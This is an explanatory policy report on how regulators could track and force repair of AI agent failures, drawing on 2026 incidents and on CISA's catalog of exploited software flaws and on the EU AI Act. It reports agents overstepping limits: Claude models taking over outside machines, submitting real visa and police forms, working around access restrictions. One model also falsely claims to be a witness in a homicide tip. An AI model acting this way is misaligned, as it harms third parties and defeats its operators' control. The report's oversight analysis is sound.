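# Tracking known AI safety failures and enforcing their repair

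## What it means to track and repair a known AI failure

Tracking a known AI failure means keeping a documented fault in an AI system on record until it has been repaired and the repair has been checked. Governments have long done this for cars, medicines and software. For AI the practice is new, and it became urgent in 2026, when companies began to disclose that their AI agents had acted on other people's computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that can browse websites, run commands and fill in forms over many steps, with little human supervision. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 such accounts published by OpenAI, Anthropic,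 Google and Meta between July and October. In about half of them, the agent reached an outside party. The writer thinks the real number is probably above 80.

Each account leaves practical questions open: who makes the developer fix a recorded failure, when the fix is due, and who decides whether it is good enough.

### The cycle

Someone first has to detect the failure. A monitor may catch it while the model is running, a reviewer may find it in the logs months later, or an outsider may complain. The finder then reports it to the people affected and to the authorities. If a regulator keeps a known-failure list (a register of documented failures), it adds an entry that describes the behaviour and names the models that show it. The regulator ranks the entry against the others, since no developer can repair everything at once, and assigns it an owner, normally the developer, and a remediation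 deadline. Remediation means both stopping the failure from recurring and putting right the harm it has already done.

A test follows the repair, preferably one that the repairer did not design. The regulator closes the entry if the evidence is good. If the evidence is poor or the deadline has passed, the regulator escalates, perhaps with a fine or a corrective order (a legally binding instruction to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall a product).

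US government guidance already describes parts of this cycle. On 16 October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate AI agents. According to the National Law Review, the agencies advise developers to define what each agent may do, monitor the model, its surrounding software and the network, and keep logs that the agent cannot alter. After an incident, the developer should preserve the evidence, shut down the affected run and pause similar agents. Before restarting, it should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions against them.

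This advice is fairly demanding on detection, repair and testing, but it offers much less on the steps that need an outsider. The agencies recommend external auditors, but the company's own leadership decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and the agents can run again, so in effect the company decides when its own failure is resolved. No regulator ranks the failure or sets a deadline for repairing it.

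### Failures and incidents

An incident is one event, with a date, a system and usually an affected party. A failure is the behaviour behind the event, which the system is liable to repeat. Behaviour counts as a failure if it breaches the developer's stated limits, a legal duty or a safety requirement, whether or not it causes harm. A company can apologise to the victim of an incident and clean up the damage without fixing the failure.

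Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, encountered this distinction over the summer. By 9 September it had disclosed four incidents in which a Claude model attacked a real organisation during a hacking exercise. The most recently disclosed one happened in January. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its practice target, tried eight times to leave the task without success, and then found a stranger's machine and took administrator control of it. Only 1% of the blocks in the model's written reasoning mentioned that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party.

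Anthropic blamed the attacks on two recurring traits, biased reasoning and recklessness. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains biased reasoning as reading the evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is doing. Recklessness is a propensity to keep trying. But The Next Web favors another diagnosis, a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. One contractor, Irregular, had built all four exercises, and in all four the models had internet access they were not supposed to have.

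Both diagnoses may well be right, since the open connection gave the models the opportunity and the reasoning led them to take it. But they call for different repairs. A contractor can correct a network setting in an afternoon, while a disposition to explain away evidence calls for retraining. A list of incidents could record the four attacks without settling what to repair, but a list of failures has to specify what needs fixing and who is to fix it. It also has to specify which models are affected, because Anthropic maintains that many of these behaviours have changed considerably from one model generation to the next.

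### Cyber incidents and control incidents

In an ordinary cyber incident, somebody attacks a computer system or the information on it. The three US agencies chose the term "SI control incident" for cases in which the AI system is the source of the trouble ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's new official word for AI). They define it as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures, explicit or implicit, that the operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight. Their examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders, so an incident can occur without anyone being hacked. It can also occur without harming anyone outside the company, as Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A control near-miss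 is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The two kinds can overlap, as they did in Australia. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency and moved on to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public reporting page, and it retrieved both public and non-public files, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. The incident was a control incident for OpenAI and an ordinary intrusion for Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

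The definition covers only "uninstructed" actions. If an attacker plants text in a web page that hijacks an agent (a prompt injection), the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed and exclude it. This suits an investigator who wants to know whether the agent departed from its mandate by itself. It suits a known-failure list less well, because a model that obeys planted instructions also has a fault, and the developer is the one who can repair it.

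### The visa applications and the Philadelphia tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes a further set of cases, which show how much of the cycle a failure can go through without a regulator running it. The report sorts the cases into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get round limits on a web tool.

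The second category contains the two cases that drew the most attention. In one, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form instead. Anthropic did not name the agency, but a State Department spokesman did and confirmed 20 visa applications, all incomplete and none processed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. One application dates from May and the other 19 from August, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

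The other case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic sells to the public. It was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street that the page mentioned, although the page described no suspect. The site flagged the tip as spam, and no detective saw it.

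Hoefer thinks the visa case looks a lot like a control incident, and that seems right, because the operator had confined the model to a practice copy and the model left it. The tip is less clear. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic's instructions barred Haiku from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit a form. So the model broke no explicit rule, unless a false statement to homicide detectives counts as destructive. Otherwise, calling the tip a control incident depends on the word "implicit" in the definition, since no operator should need to write down that an agent must not lie to the police. That reading seems fair, though a developer facing a penalty would probably contest it.

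Anthropic detected both incidents itself, but late. It found them in late September, told the police on 7 October and the State Department on 8 October, and briefed the White House, whose Super Intelligence Force replied that reporting and repair were "not optional" for any AI company. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public record therefore consists of the company's report and whatever the victims chose to add.

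A regulator with a list would then have had to decide what to enter. Anthropic's convenient category groups cases with different causes. A broken practice page triggered the visa form case, and a gap in the instructions triggered the tip case. In another evaluation, Anthropic told Haiku to stop before the final submission, but Haiku submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. A single entry for the category would need at least three repairs, and a developer could report progress after finishing any one of them.

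The parties disagreed about how to rank the cases. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and the cases as significantly less severe than the attacks it had disclosed earlier. The police called the delay unacceptable and stressed how serious it is for an AI system to pose as a witness. In Australia, Services Australia rated the Medicare breach low-impact, while the deputy prime minister called the situation "fundamentally unacceptable". In both disputes, one side graded the damage and the other graded what the behaviour might do next time, on a site without a spam filter. A regulator has to choose one of these scales or combine them, and almost none of the 2026 cases in this category would rank high by damage alone.

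As part of the repair, Anthropic ended the automated test that had produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It cut live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, and it dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. These measures contain the failure without changing the models. To address the failure closer to its cause, Anthropic is also fixing or removing the training environments that reward a model for working around restrictions, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. It announced no change to web access in the products that customers use, according to Search Engine Journal, and Haiku is one of those products.

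Anthropic also ran its new blocking tools against the reported cases, and they stopped every one. This is the replay test that the three agencies recommend. It is necessary but rather weak, because the engineers knew the cases when they prepared the tools, and the next failure will take a different form. Anthropic will decide for itself when to close the matter and turn the internet back on. The police have said they will review the company's report, but they have no power to keep the matter open.

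### Three clocks

Hoefer sees "at least three different clocks" in the Philadelphia episode. A regulator could use the ones that run from the event to its detection, from detection to the notification of those affected, and from notification to repair. Members of Congress had already asked for some of these dates. In a letter about the July disclosures (Office of Representative Casar, 2026), they asked Anthropic when each test began, when the model got into other companies' systems, and when Anthropic learned of it.

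| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notification | Notification to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia tip (Anthropic) | 72 days | 9 days | Test already stopped when police heard; retraining has no known end date |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | Four to five months for the May form; three weeks to two months for the August forms | One to two and a half weeks | Live internet cut by 9 October; retraining has no known end date |
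| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | Portal offline after 5 days; date of any change to the agent not known |

The press gave two headline numbers, 72 days for the tip and 84 for Medicare. The first holds up. It is the gap between 18 July and 28 September, and the September date is the one that Anthropic itself gave the police, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The second, from Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, is a day too long. It runs from the American date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of OpenAI's email, 10 September. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament put both events on Australian time, and there the gap is 83 days. (An Associated Press story in KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department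 website prompts rebuke* (2026) places the breach on 18 July, a month late.)

A larger problem is that the 72 days cover only detection, while the Medicare figure covers both detection and notification. From event to notification, Anthropic took 81 days and OpenAI took 83. Anthropic was slow to detect the event but then told the police within nine days. OpenAI had the breach in its internal records by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of runs, but took at least another 29 days to send an email.

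If the law required companies to notify victims within, say, three days of discovery, both companies would have missed the deadline, OpenAI by more. But the rule would not have shortened the 72 days, because the deadline starts to run only when somebody finds something. It might even reward a developer for not looking. Victims can also lose evidence during the delay. According to the TechRadar piece, organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days, which would have left Services Australia about a week.

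Notification also needs its own definition. OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia provides for tip-offs from the public and checks once a day. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. Ministers were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September, twelve days after the email. A developer could reasonably count the email as notification, while a victim could reasonably count only the briefing.

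The third clock has the fewest numbers, mainly because two parties have something to repair. Services Australia fixed the security gap the agent used by closing the portal and moving the data to more secure systems. OpenAI is responsible for repairing whatever led the agent to push past repeated blocks, which closing the portal does not fix.

### Who could run the cycle

In the United States, the most likely candidate is the Super Intelligence Force. MeriTalk (2026) reports that President Trump set it up on 4 October 2026 and that it has 120 days to send him its recommendations. In the European Union, the most likely candidate is the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The United Kingdom has no single AI regulator. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models but cannot order changes to them, and existing bodies such as the data-protection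 and communications regulators handle enforcement.

People hold five broad positions on what such a body should do. Some want a public list of known failures with a binding repair date for each, modelled on CISA's catalogue of exploited software flaws. Others prefer a regulator that can order a company to fix its product or take it off the market. A third group wants independent auditors to inspect developers, and developers to respond to the findings. A fourth prioritizes reporting and would protect companies that disclose failures from punishment, because it believes companies report less when they fear punishment. A fifth holds that existing law and the commitments companies have already made are mostly sufficient.

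They disagree most about whether a developer can fix a failure in an AI model, and show that it has done so, by a given date, and about what a regulator can do to a private company that misses the date.

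## A public list with binding deadlines

Supporters of a public list of AI failures can point to a similar list for software. Since November 2021, the cybersecurity agency CISA has published the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which lists software flaws that attackers have used. Each entry has a due date, and a CISA order called a binding operational directive requires federal civilian agencies to deal with the flaw by then. Supporters want a public list for AI that gives each known failure an entry and a repair deadline.

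The best argument for CISA's catalog of exploited software flaws is that it directs agencies' attention to the flaws attackers use. In the catalog's early days, the national database of software flaws held more than 160,000 entries, and agencies mostly ranked them by a severity score, which estimates how bad an attack could be. But according to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the catalog, attackers had exploited fewer than 4% of known flaws. They used 42% of those on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. An agency that worked in order of severity was therefore spending most of its effort on flaws that nobody would attack and reaching the dangerous ones late.

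The same reasoning applies to AI developers, who know of many ways to make their models misbehave and can always say they are working on fixes. A short public list of misbehaviours that have occurred in the real world, each with a repair deadline, would let outsiders ask whether a particular repair is finished and expect a yes or no.

### What admits a flaw to the catalog

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains the three conditions under which CISA lists a flaw. One is that the flaw has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. CISA sponsors the numbering system, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs it. Software vendors, research groups and other authorised bodies assign the numbers, which let people confirm that they are discussing the same flaw.

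CISA also requires reliable evidence of exploitation, meaning that somebody ran malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. A failed attempt counts, and so does an attack on a honeypot, a decoy machine set up to attract intruders. Scanning, security research and published demonstration code do not count. If CISA is not fully confident in a report, it makes an internal note and keeps the flaw off the list.

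Finally, the affected organisation must have a clear action to take, usually installing the vendor's update. If the product can no longer be updated, the action is to remove it from the network.

The whole scheme depends on this last condition. When a KEV deadline starts, the vendor has normally already written the repair, and the agency only has to install it. A frontier developer given a deadline to fix an AI failure would first have to invent the repair, and people disagree about whether anyone can do that by a set date.

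Entries in CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* are short. One covers a tampered open-source component that could expose its users' access keys. It gives a description, the type of weakness, whether ransomware gangs are known to use the flaw ("unknown"), the required action, the date of listing (18 March 2025), the due date (8 April 2025) and some links. It has no field for whether the flaw is fixed, because thousands of organisations may run the same software and each has to fix its own copy. The entry stays up after any one of them has done so. CISA removes an entry only if the vendor's update does more damage than the flaw, and restores it once the vendor has fixed the update.

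### From flat deadlines to tiers

Under BOD 22-01, agencies had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. CISA could shorten these periods in an emergency. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) found from the due dates that CISA soon settled on three weeks as the usual period. CISA granted no waivers, so an agency that could not patch a machine had to take it off the network.

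Agencies also had to report their progress, at first every quarter and later through an automated dashboard or every two weeks. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that they faced no penalty for missing a deadline. The deadlines were still legally binding, under a statute that governs federal agencies but not private companies.

CISA replaced this directive on 10 June 2026 with *BOD 26-04* (2026), which lets agencies defer repairing low-risk flaws so that they can repair dangerous ones faster. The deadline depends on whether outsiders can reach the machine over a public network, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether a successful attack would give partial or total control. CISA publishes its own answers to the last three questions, so agencies have little to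 dispute.

The table rearranges the 16 combinations in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide for agencies that must apply the directive.

| Machine publicly reachable? | Attack automatable? | Control gained | Deadline if listed | Deadline if not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
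| Yes | No | Total | 3 days and forensic check | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic check | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

CVE-2019-1068 is an old flaw in Microsoft SQL Server that lets an attacker run code remotely. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a compliance site, reports that CISA gave it a three-day deadline this August. Before the listing, an agency with the flaw on a server exposed to the public internet, where an attacker would gain total control, had three days to fix it if attackers could automate the attack and 14 if they could not. Now the agency has three days either way and must also look for signs of a break-in. Taking the server off the public internet extends the deadline to 14 days, but only if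 attackers cannot automate the attack.

So an agency can get more time to repair a flaw by making it less dangerous in the meantime. That seems a good rule to copy for AI, because a developer can often restrict a model much sooner than it can retrain one.

The forensic check would be worth copying too. CISA's guidance, as Inside Privacy summarises it, gives an agency two hours to establish which systems a new listing affects, a day to preserve evidence and install critical patches, and three days to report what it found. A new entry on an AI list could likewise require the developer to search its old logs for the same behaviour. The search would find earlier, unnoticed cases of the listed failure, which a duty to notify victims would not.

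It is too early to know how the tiers perform, because agencies do not have to meet them in every case until December. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and points out that the guidance does not address flaws without a patch. Denis Calderone, a security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, asks who will make sure that agencies assess their risks properly after deep cuts to CISA's budget and staff.

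BOD 26-04 reaches private suppliers only through their contracts with agencies, which CISA has told agencies to review. FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use, has made its own matching rules compulsory from 7 December and will revoke the certification of any service that is not following them after 7 March 2027 (FedRAMP, 2026). A supplier can therefore lose federal business for ignoring the new rules, whereas an agency that missed a deadline under the old directive lost nothing. Neither BOD 26-04 nor the FedRAMP rules would apply to a developer that does not sell to the government.

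### Do listing and deadlines speed up repair?

Edwards has the widest sample, covering more than a million organisations in 2023. He works for Bitsight, a security-ratings company that scans organisations from outside, over the internet. Organisations took 174 days to fix half of the listed flaws that Bitsight detected, and 621 days to fix half of the unlisted ones. CISA has since advertised that organisations fix listed flaws 3.5 times faster, but this appears to be the ratio of Edwards's two figures, not a second measurement.

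The comparison overstates the list's effect, because listed flaws are more severe to begin with. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws in the sample had the top severity rating, compared with 30% of the others. Among flaws with that rating, organisations fixed the listed ones 2.6 times faster. They fixed listed flaws 1.8 times faster at the next level down, and at close to the same speed as unlisted ones at the medium level. Even these differences are probably due in part to the attacks themselves, since a flaw under active attack gets into the news and worries people whether or not CISA lists it. Bitsight could also see only about a fifth of the catalog, mostly flaws in internet-facing machines.

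Edwards reports that organisations fixed 40% of listed flaws by CISA's deadline. Federal agencies, the only ones required to meet it, had an on-time rate 63% higher than everyone else's, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For the most severe flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations fixed 34.2%.

This comparison is the closest thing to a test of binding deadlines, because everyone can read the list but only some readers have to act on it. The test is imperfect because CISA also scans agencies' public-facing systems and alerts them to what it finds, and large organisations tend to repair flaws faster than small ones anyway. Still, the comparison suggests that a duty to repair has some effect even without a fine. The effect seems modest, since agencies missed the deadline nearly half the time on severe flaws that had to be fixed within a week.

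CISA's figures for federal agencies are more favorable, though CISA was evaluating its own program. In 2023, as The Record reported, it announced that the share of listed flaws left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72%. Agencies fixed listed flaws nine days faster than unlisted ones on average, and 36 days faster on internet-facing machines. The nine-day difference is much smaller than Edwards's gap of more than a year, perhaps because an older directive already set agencies deadlines for many severe flaws outside the catalog.

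The trend has recently reversed. The more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's 2026 breach report fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted research, so the decline is probably not due to AI helping attackers find flaws.

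Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, blames the workload. He works for Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records from four years. Each record is one flaw on one machine, and the number involving listed flaws grew by 78% in a year, from 296 million to 527 million. After 28 days, 35% were still open, up from 27% in 2024. Yet the median time from detection to closure held steady at nine days. Verizon's figure of 43 days is longer because it measures the time to fix a flaw fully across a company, not on each machine. A company that patches 95 of its 100 servers in a week has closed most of its records quickly but has not fully fixed the flaw.

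Abbasi concludes that manual repair has hit a limit and that organisations need automation. Qualys sells automation, so readers may discount that advice, but the numbers are still some evidence that a deadline helps people decide what to fix first without increasing how much they can fix. A list that grows faster than its readers can make repairs would therefore become less effective. The tiers in BOD 26-04 partly address this problem.

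An AI list would start from a much better position. TechRadar counted roughly 30 published accounts across four companies, or a handful each. That number might grow, though. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to find its cases, and other developers may find many once they search as thoroughly.

### A draft entry for an AI failure

Two of CISA's conditions for listing would transfer to AI fairly easily. Failed attempts count, so the Philadelphia tip would qualify even though a spam filter caught it. A researcher's trick for making a chatbot misbehave would stay off the list until somebody used it outside the lab, because laboratory demonstrations do not count. Evaluations with live internet access fall in between, but a failure there ought to count because the websites they reach are real.

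The requirement that a listed failure have a clear repair does not transfer well to AI. Applied strictly, it would exclude most AI failures, including those the public most wants listed. A regulator would therefore have to list a failure before anyone knows how to fix it, and accept restricting the model as a sufficient first action.

The argument from attention also has a gap. CISA could show that attackers had used fewer than 4% of known flaws, so it knew that listing only those flaws would leave out mostly harmless ones. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. Some behaviours seen only in testing may be more dangerous than those already seen in real use, and a list modelled on the KEV catalog would omit them.

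Here is a possible entry for one of the failures Anthropic reported in October, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a web form that Anthropic had told it not to submit. The wording, dates and test are illustrative.

| Field | Draft AI entry | Counterpart in the KEV catalog |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A number from a body that does not yet exist | CVE number |
| Behaviour | Submits a web form after an instruction to stop before submission | Description and type of weakness |
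| Affected versions | Claude Haiku 4.5; Anthropic to check its other models | Vendor and product |
| Trigger | Forms with several pages, when the model expects another confirmation page | No separate field |
| Severity | In a product on sale; recurs without an attacker; partial loss of control | Whether ransomware gangs use it; BOD 26-04 adds the other factors |
| Owner | Anthropic | Each agency that runs the software |
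| Required action | Block final submissions, then correct the behaviour | Install the update or remove the product |
| Due date | 3 days for the block, 60 days for the correction | One date |
| Test for closure | No submission in 300 new tasks that outside testers write and Anthropic has not seen | None |

The due dates come from applying the BOD 26-04 questions by analogy. Haiku is commercially available, so the failure counts as exposed. The failure needs no attacker and will recur whenever a form has the wrong layout, which is at least as bad as an attack that can be automated. The model oversteps on one kind of task and does not take over a system, so the impact is partial. A listed flaw with these answers has a three-day deadline.

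A developer is unlikely to retrain and retest a model in three days, but it could block the final click in that time. So the entry needs one deadline for containing the failure and a later one for correcting it. The 60-day deadline for correction comes from CISA's longest fixed period, and an engineer might well argue for more. The three-day deadline would also have applied to the products customers use, which Anthropic's October restrictions did not cover.

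Responsibility for repairs is simpler to assign than in the software catalog. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once, whereas CISA has to follow up with each agency separately. This advantage doesn't extend to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so a regulator would have to follow up with the people who use them.

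Identifying the affected version is harder. A developer can alter a hosted model without changing its name, so a customer may not know whether the listed version is the one in use. Other models, like the one that submitted the visa forms, have no public name. A regulator would have to require developers to share their internal version numbers and report each change that might bring the failure back.

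Assigning an identifier requires someone to decide whether two reports describe the same failure. CVE's numbering authorities do this for software, where checking the code can often settle the question. With AI, people would be comparing behaviour, and could easily group together failures with different causes, as Anthropic did with its submitted forms.

The test for closing an entry is the one field with no counterpart in lists of software vulnerabilities. An agency can check whether it has installed an update, but a model's behaviour varies from one attempt to the next. Even 300 trials without a failure show only, at 95% confidence, that the model fails less than about 1% of the time on tasks like those in the test. It is disputed whether such a result can ever justify closing an entry.

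Someone also has to run the test. CISA checks agencies partly by scanning their systems from the outside, and admits that these scans miss flaws deep inside a network. An AI regulator would have a similar problem. It could buy access to Haiku and run the 300 tasks itself, but not with the internal agent that got into the Medicare portal or the model that submitted the visa applications. For those, it would have to take the developer's word or get access from inside the company.

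### What AI already has

Several public or shared records of AI trouble exist, and none of the main ones sets a deadline for repair.

The AI Incident Database gathers press reports of harm from AI systems. The Partnership on AI opened it in 2020, and a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. The editors group reports of the same event under one number and name the alleged developer and the people harmed. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, online since 2023, does similar work largely by machine, sorting news stories from around the world. Both show what kinds of things go wrong, but neither requires a developer to respond to a listed incident or repair anything. They also depend on the press, which learned of most of the 2026 cases only when the developers chose to publish them.

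MITRE, which runs CVE, has collected reports of AI incidents since 2024 through its AI Incident Sharing scheme. Companies submit reports in confidence, and MITRE passes anonymised versions to other participants, who can use them to protect their own systems. Companies are more willing to report on these terms, but the public cannot see who has the problem, so the scheme puts no pressure on anyone to fix it.

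*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a blueprint for a list of known failures. It proposes a standard form for reporting a flaw in a general-purpose AI system, with fields for the affected versions, the behaviour, the policy it violates and its severity. Developers would run programmes to receive these reports and promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer whose system might share the flaw, since a trick that works on one company's model often works on another's.

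This would build the kind of reporting and numbering system that already existed when CISA started its KEV catalog. It would not set deadlines. A regulator could add those later, but could hardly do so without such a system.

Developers' own disclosure policies leave the same gap. OpenAI's bug bounty, opened in 2023, offered to pay for reports of ordinary security flaws in its services but excluded problems with what its models say. Its 2025 policy on flaws it finds in other people's software leaves the timing of disclosure open by default. A policy like that sets no limit on a delay like OpenAI's in the Medicare case.

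### Listing a failure without teaching it

Opponents of a public list worry that describing how a model fails will teach people to make it fail. CISA largely avoids this problem by listing only flaws that attackers already exploit and defenders can already act on, so publication helps the defenders more.

The danger of publishing an AI failure depends on the failure. A criminal gains little from knowing that Haiku may submit a form too early. But some failures are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. If a jailbreak makes the model explain how to build a weapon, anyone who reads a description of it can repeat the attack by typing the same prompt. The developer may not have a complete fix when the description is published.

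Software security handles this by publishing that a flaw exists before publishing what it is. A CVE number can be "reserved", meaning that it exists while the details remain private. Edwards gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that became public in October 2021, almost four weeks before its formal CVE record. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, also publishes a deadline. It gives vendors 90 days to produce a fix. Since 2025, within about a week of reporting a flaw to the vendor, it has announced which product is affected and when the 90 days run out, while withholding the technical details. Outsiders therefore know the deadline but learn almost nothing they could use in an attack.

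An AI list could work the same way. For each failure, the regulator would publish the identifier, owner, affected product, severity and due dates, and whether the developer had met those dates. It would withhold the trigger until the developer had contained the failure. It would keep the closure test private for longer, because a developer that has seen the questions can train a model to pass them without fixing much else.

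This would leave a hospital or bank that uses the model knowing that something was wrong but not what to avoid, so the regulator would have to brief affected customers in confidence. It would also have to brief rival developers if their models might share the failure, and every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

The secrecy also needs a time limit, or a developer could keep an embarrassing trigger hidden by never finishing the repair. Project Zero's 90 days would be a reasonable starting point for most failures. But if a jailbreak yields weapons instructions, publishing it on day 91 would put the public at risk because of the developer's delay. The regulator would do better to keep the trigger private and act against the developer. CISA never had to act against developers under BOD 22-01, and an AI regulator that copied only CISA's catalog would have no means of doing so.

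## A regulator that can order a company to fix or withdraw its product

CISA can order federal agencies to repair their computers, but it has no such power over private companies' products. Regulators of cars and medicines can order the maker of a dangerous product to correct it, stop selling it or take it back, and some people want a regulator with the same power over AI developers. In October, such a regulator could have ordered Anthropic to stop Claude Haiku 4.5 from submitting web forms, and to take the model off sale if the company could not do so.

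The main argument for this power is that a developer may lose customers to its rivals if it restricts a popular model, so it has a good reason to keep selling the model while it works on the repair. An order takes away that choice, and the regulator can send the same order to every rival whose model has the same fault.

The European Union has largely written into law the power to order a company to fix or withdraw its AI product. In November 2026 three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked EU leaders to use that power in full. Their open letter calls on the European Commission to follow its questions to developers with evaluations and, eventually, fines and removal from the market (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

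### From an incident report to an order

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and systems, which are products built on a model. The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Anthropic's largest models almost certainly qualify, but Haiku, its smallest, may not.

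Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The 20 visa applications and the Philadelphia tip would probably not have counted as serious even if they had happened in Europe, because their consequences were so minor.

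The Act does not define "undue delay" in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. The Code is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code has no step for the AI Office to confirm that the incident is resolved.

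These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved. If the five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had on record by 12 August, OpenAI would have owed a report by 17 August, more than three weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to the AI Office, and Article 55 does not require a developer to tell the victim.

If the AI Office is not satisfied with a report, it can request documents and information under Article 91. Mondaq explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. If the answer is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, through the developer's programming interface or with deeper access that can include the source code. It can also start an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific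 Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on the Act.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties on documentation and copyright, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. People disagree about whether that is enough to influence the largest companies. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission has held these powers since 2 August 2026.

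The Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk only after it has run an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to the Union. The failures recorded so far would not easily meet that standard. A model that submits forms too early is worrying, but it is hard to call that a systemic risk to the Union. The text sets no such condition for a withdrawal, though a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for the harsher measure.

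A developer can also offer commitments in talks with the AI Office. The Commission can then make those commitments legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This could be more useful than the threat of a recall. For example, Anthropic can currently end its ban on live internet access in internal evaluations whenever it likes. If the Commission had made that ban binding, it would have grounds to act if Anthropic lifted it too early.

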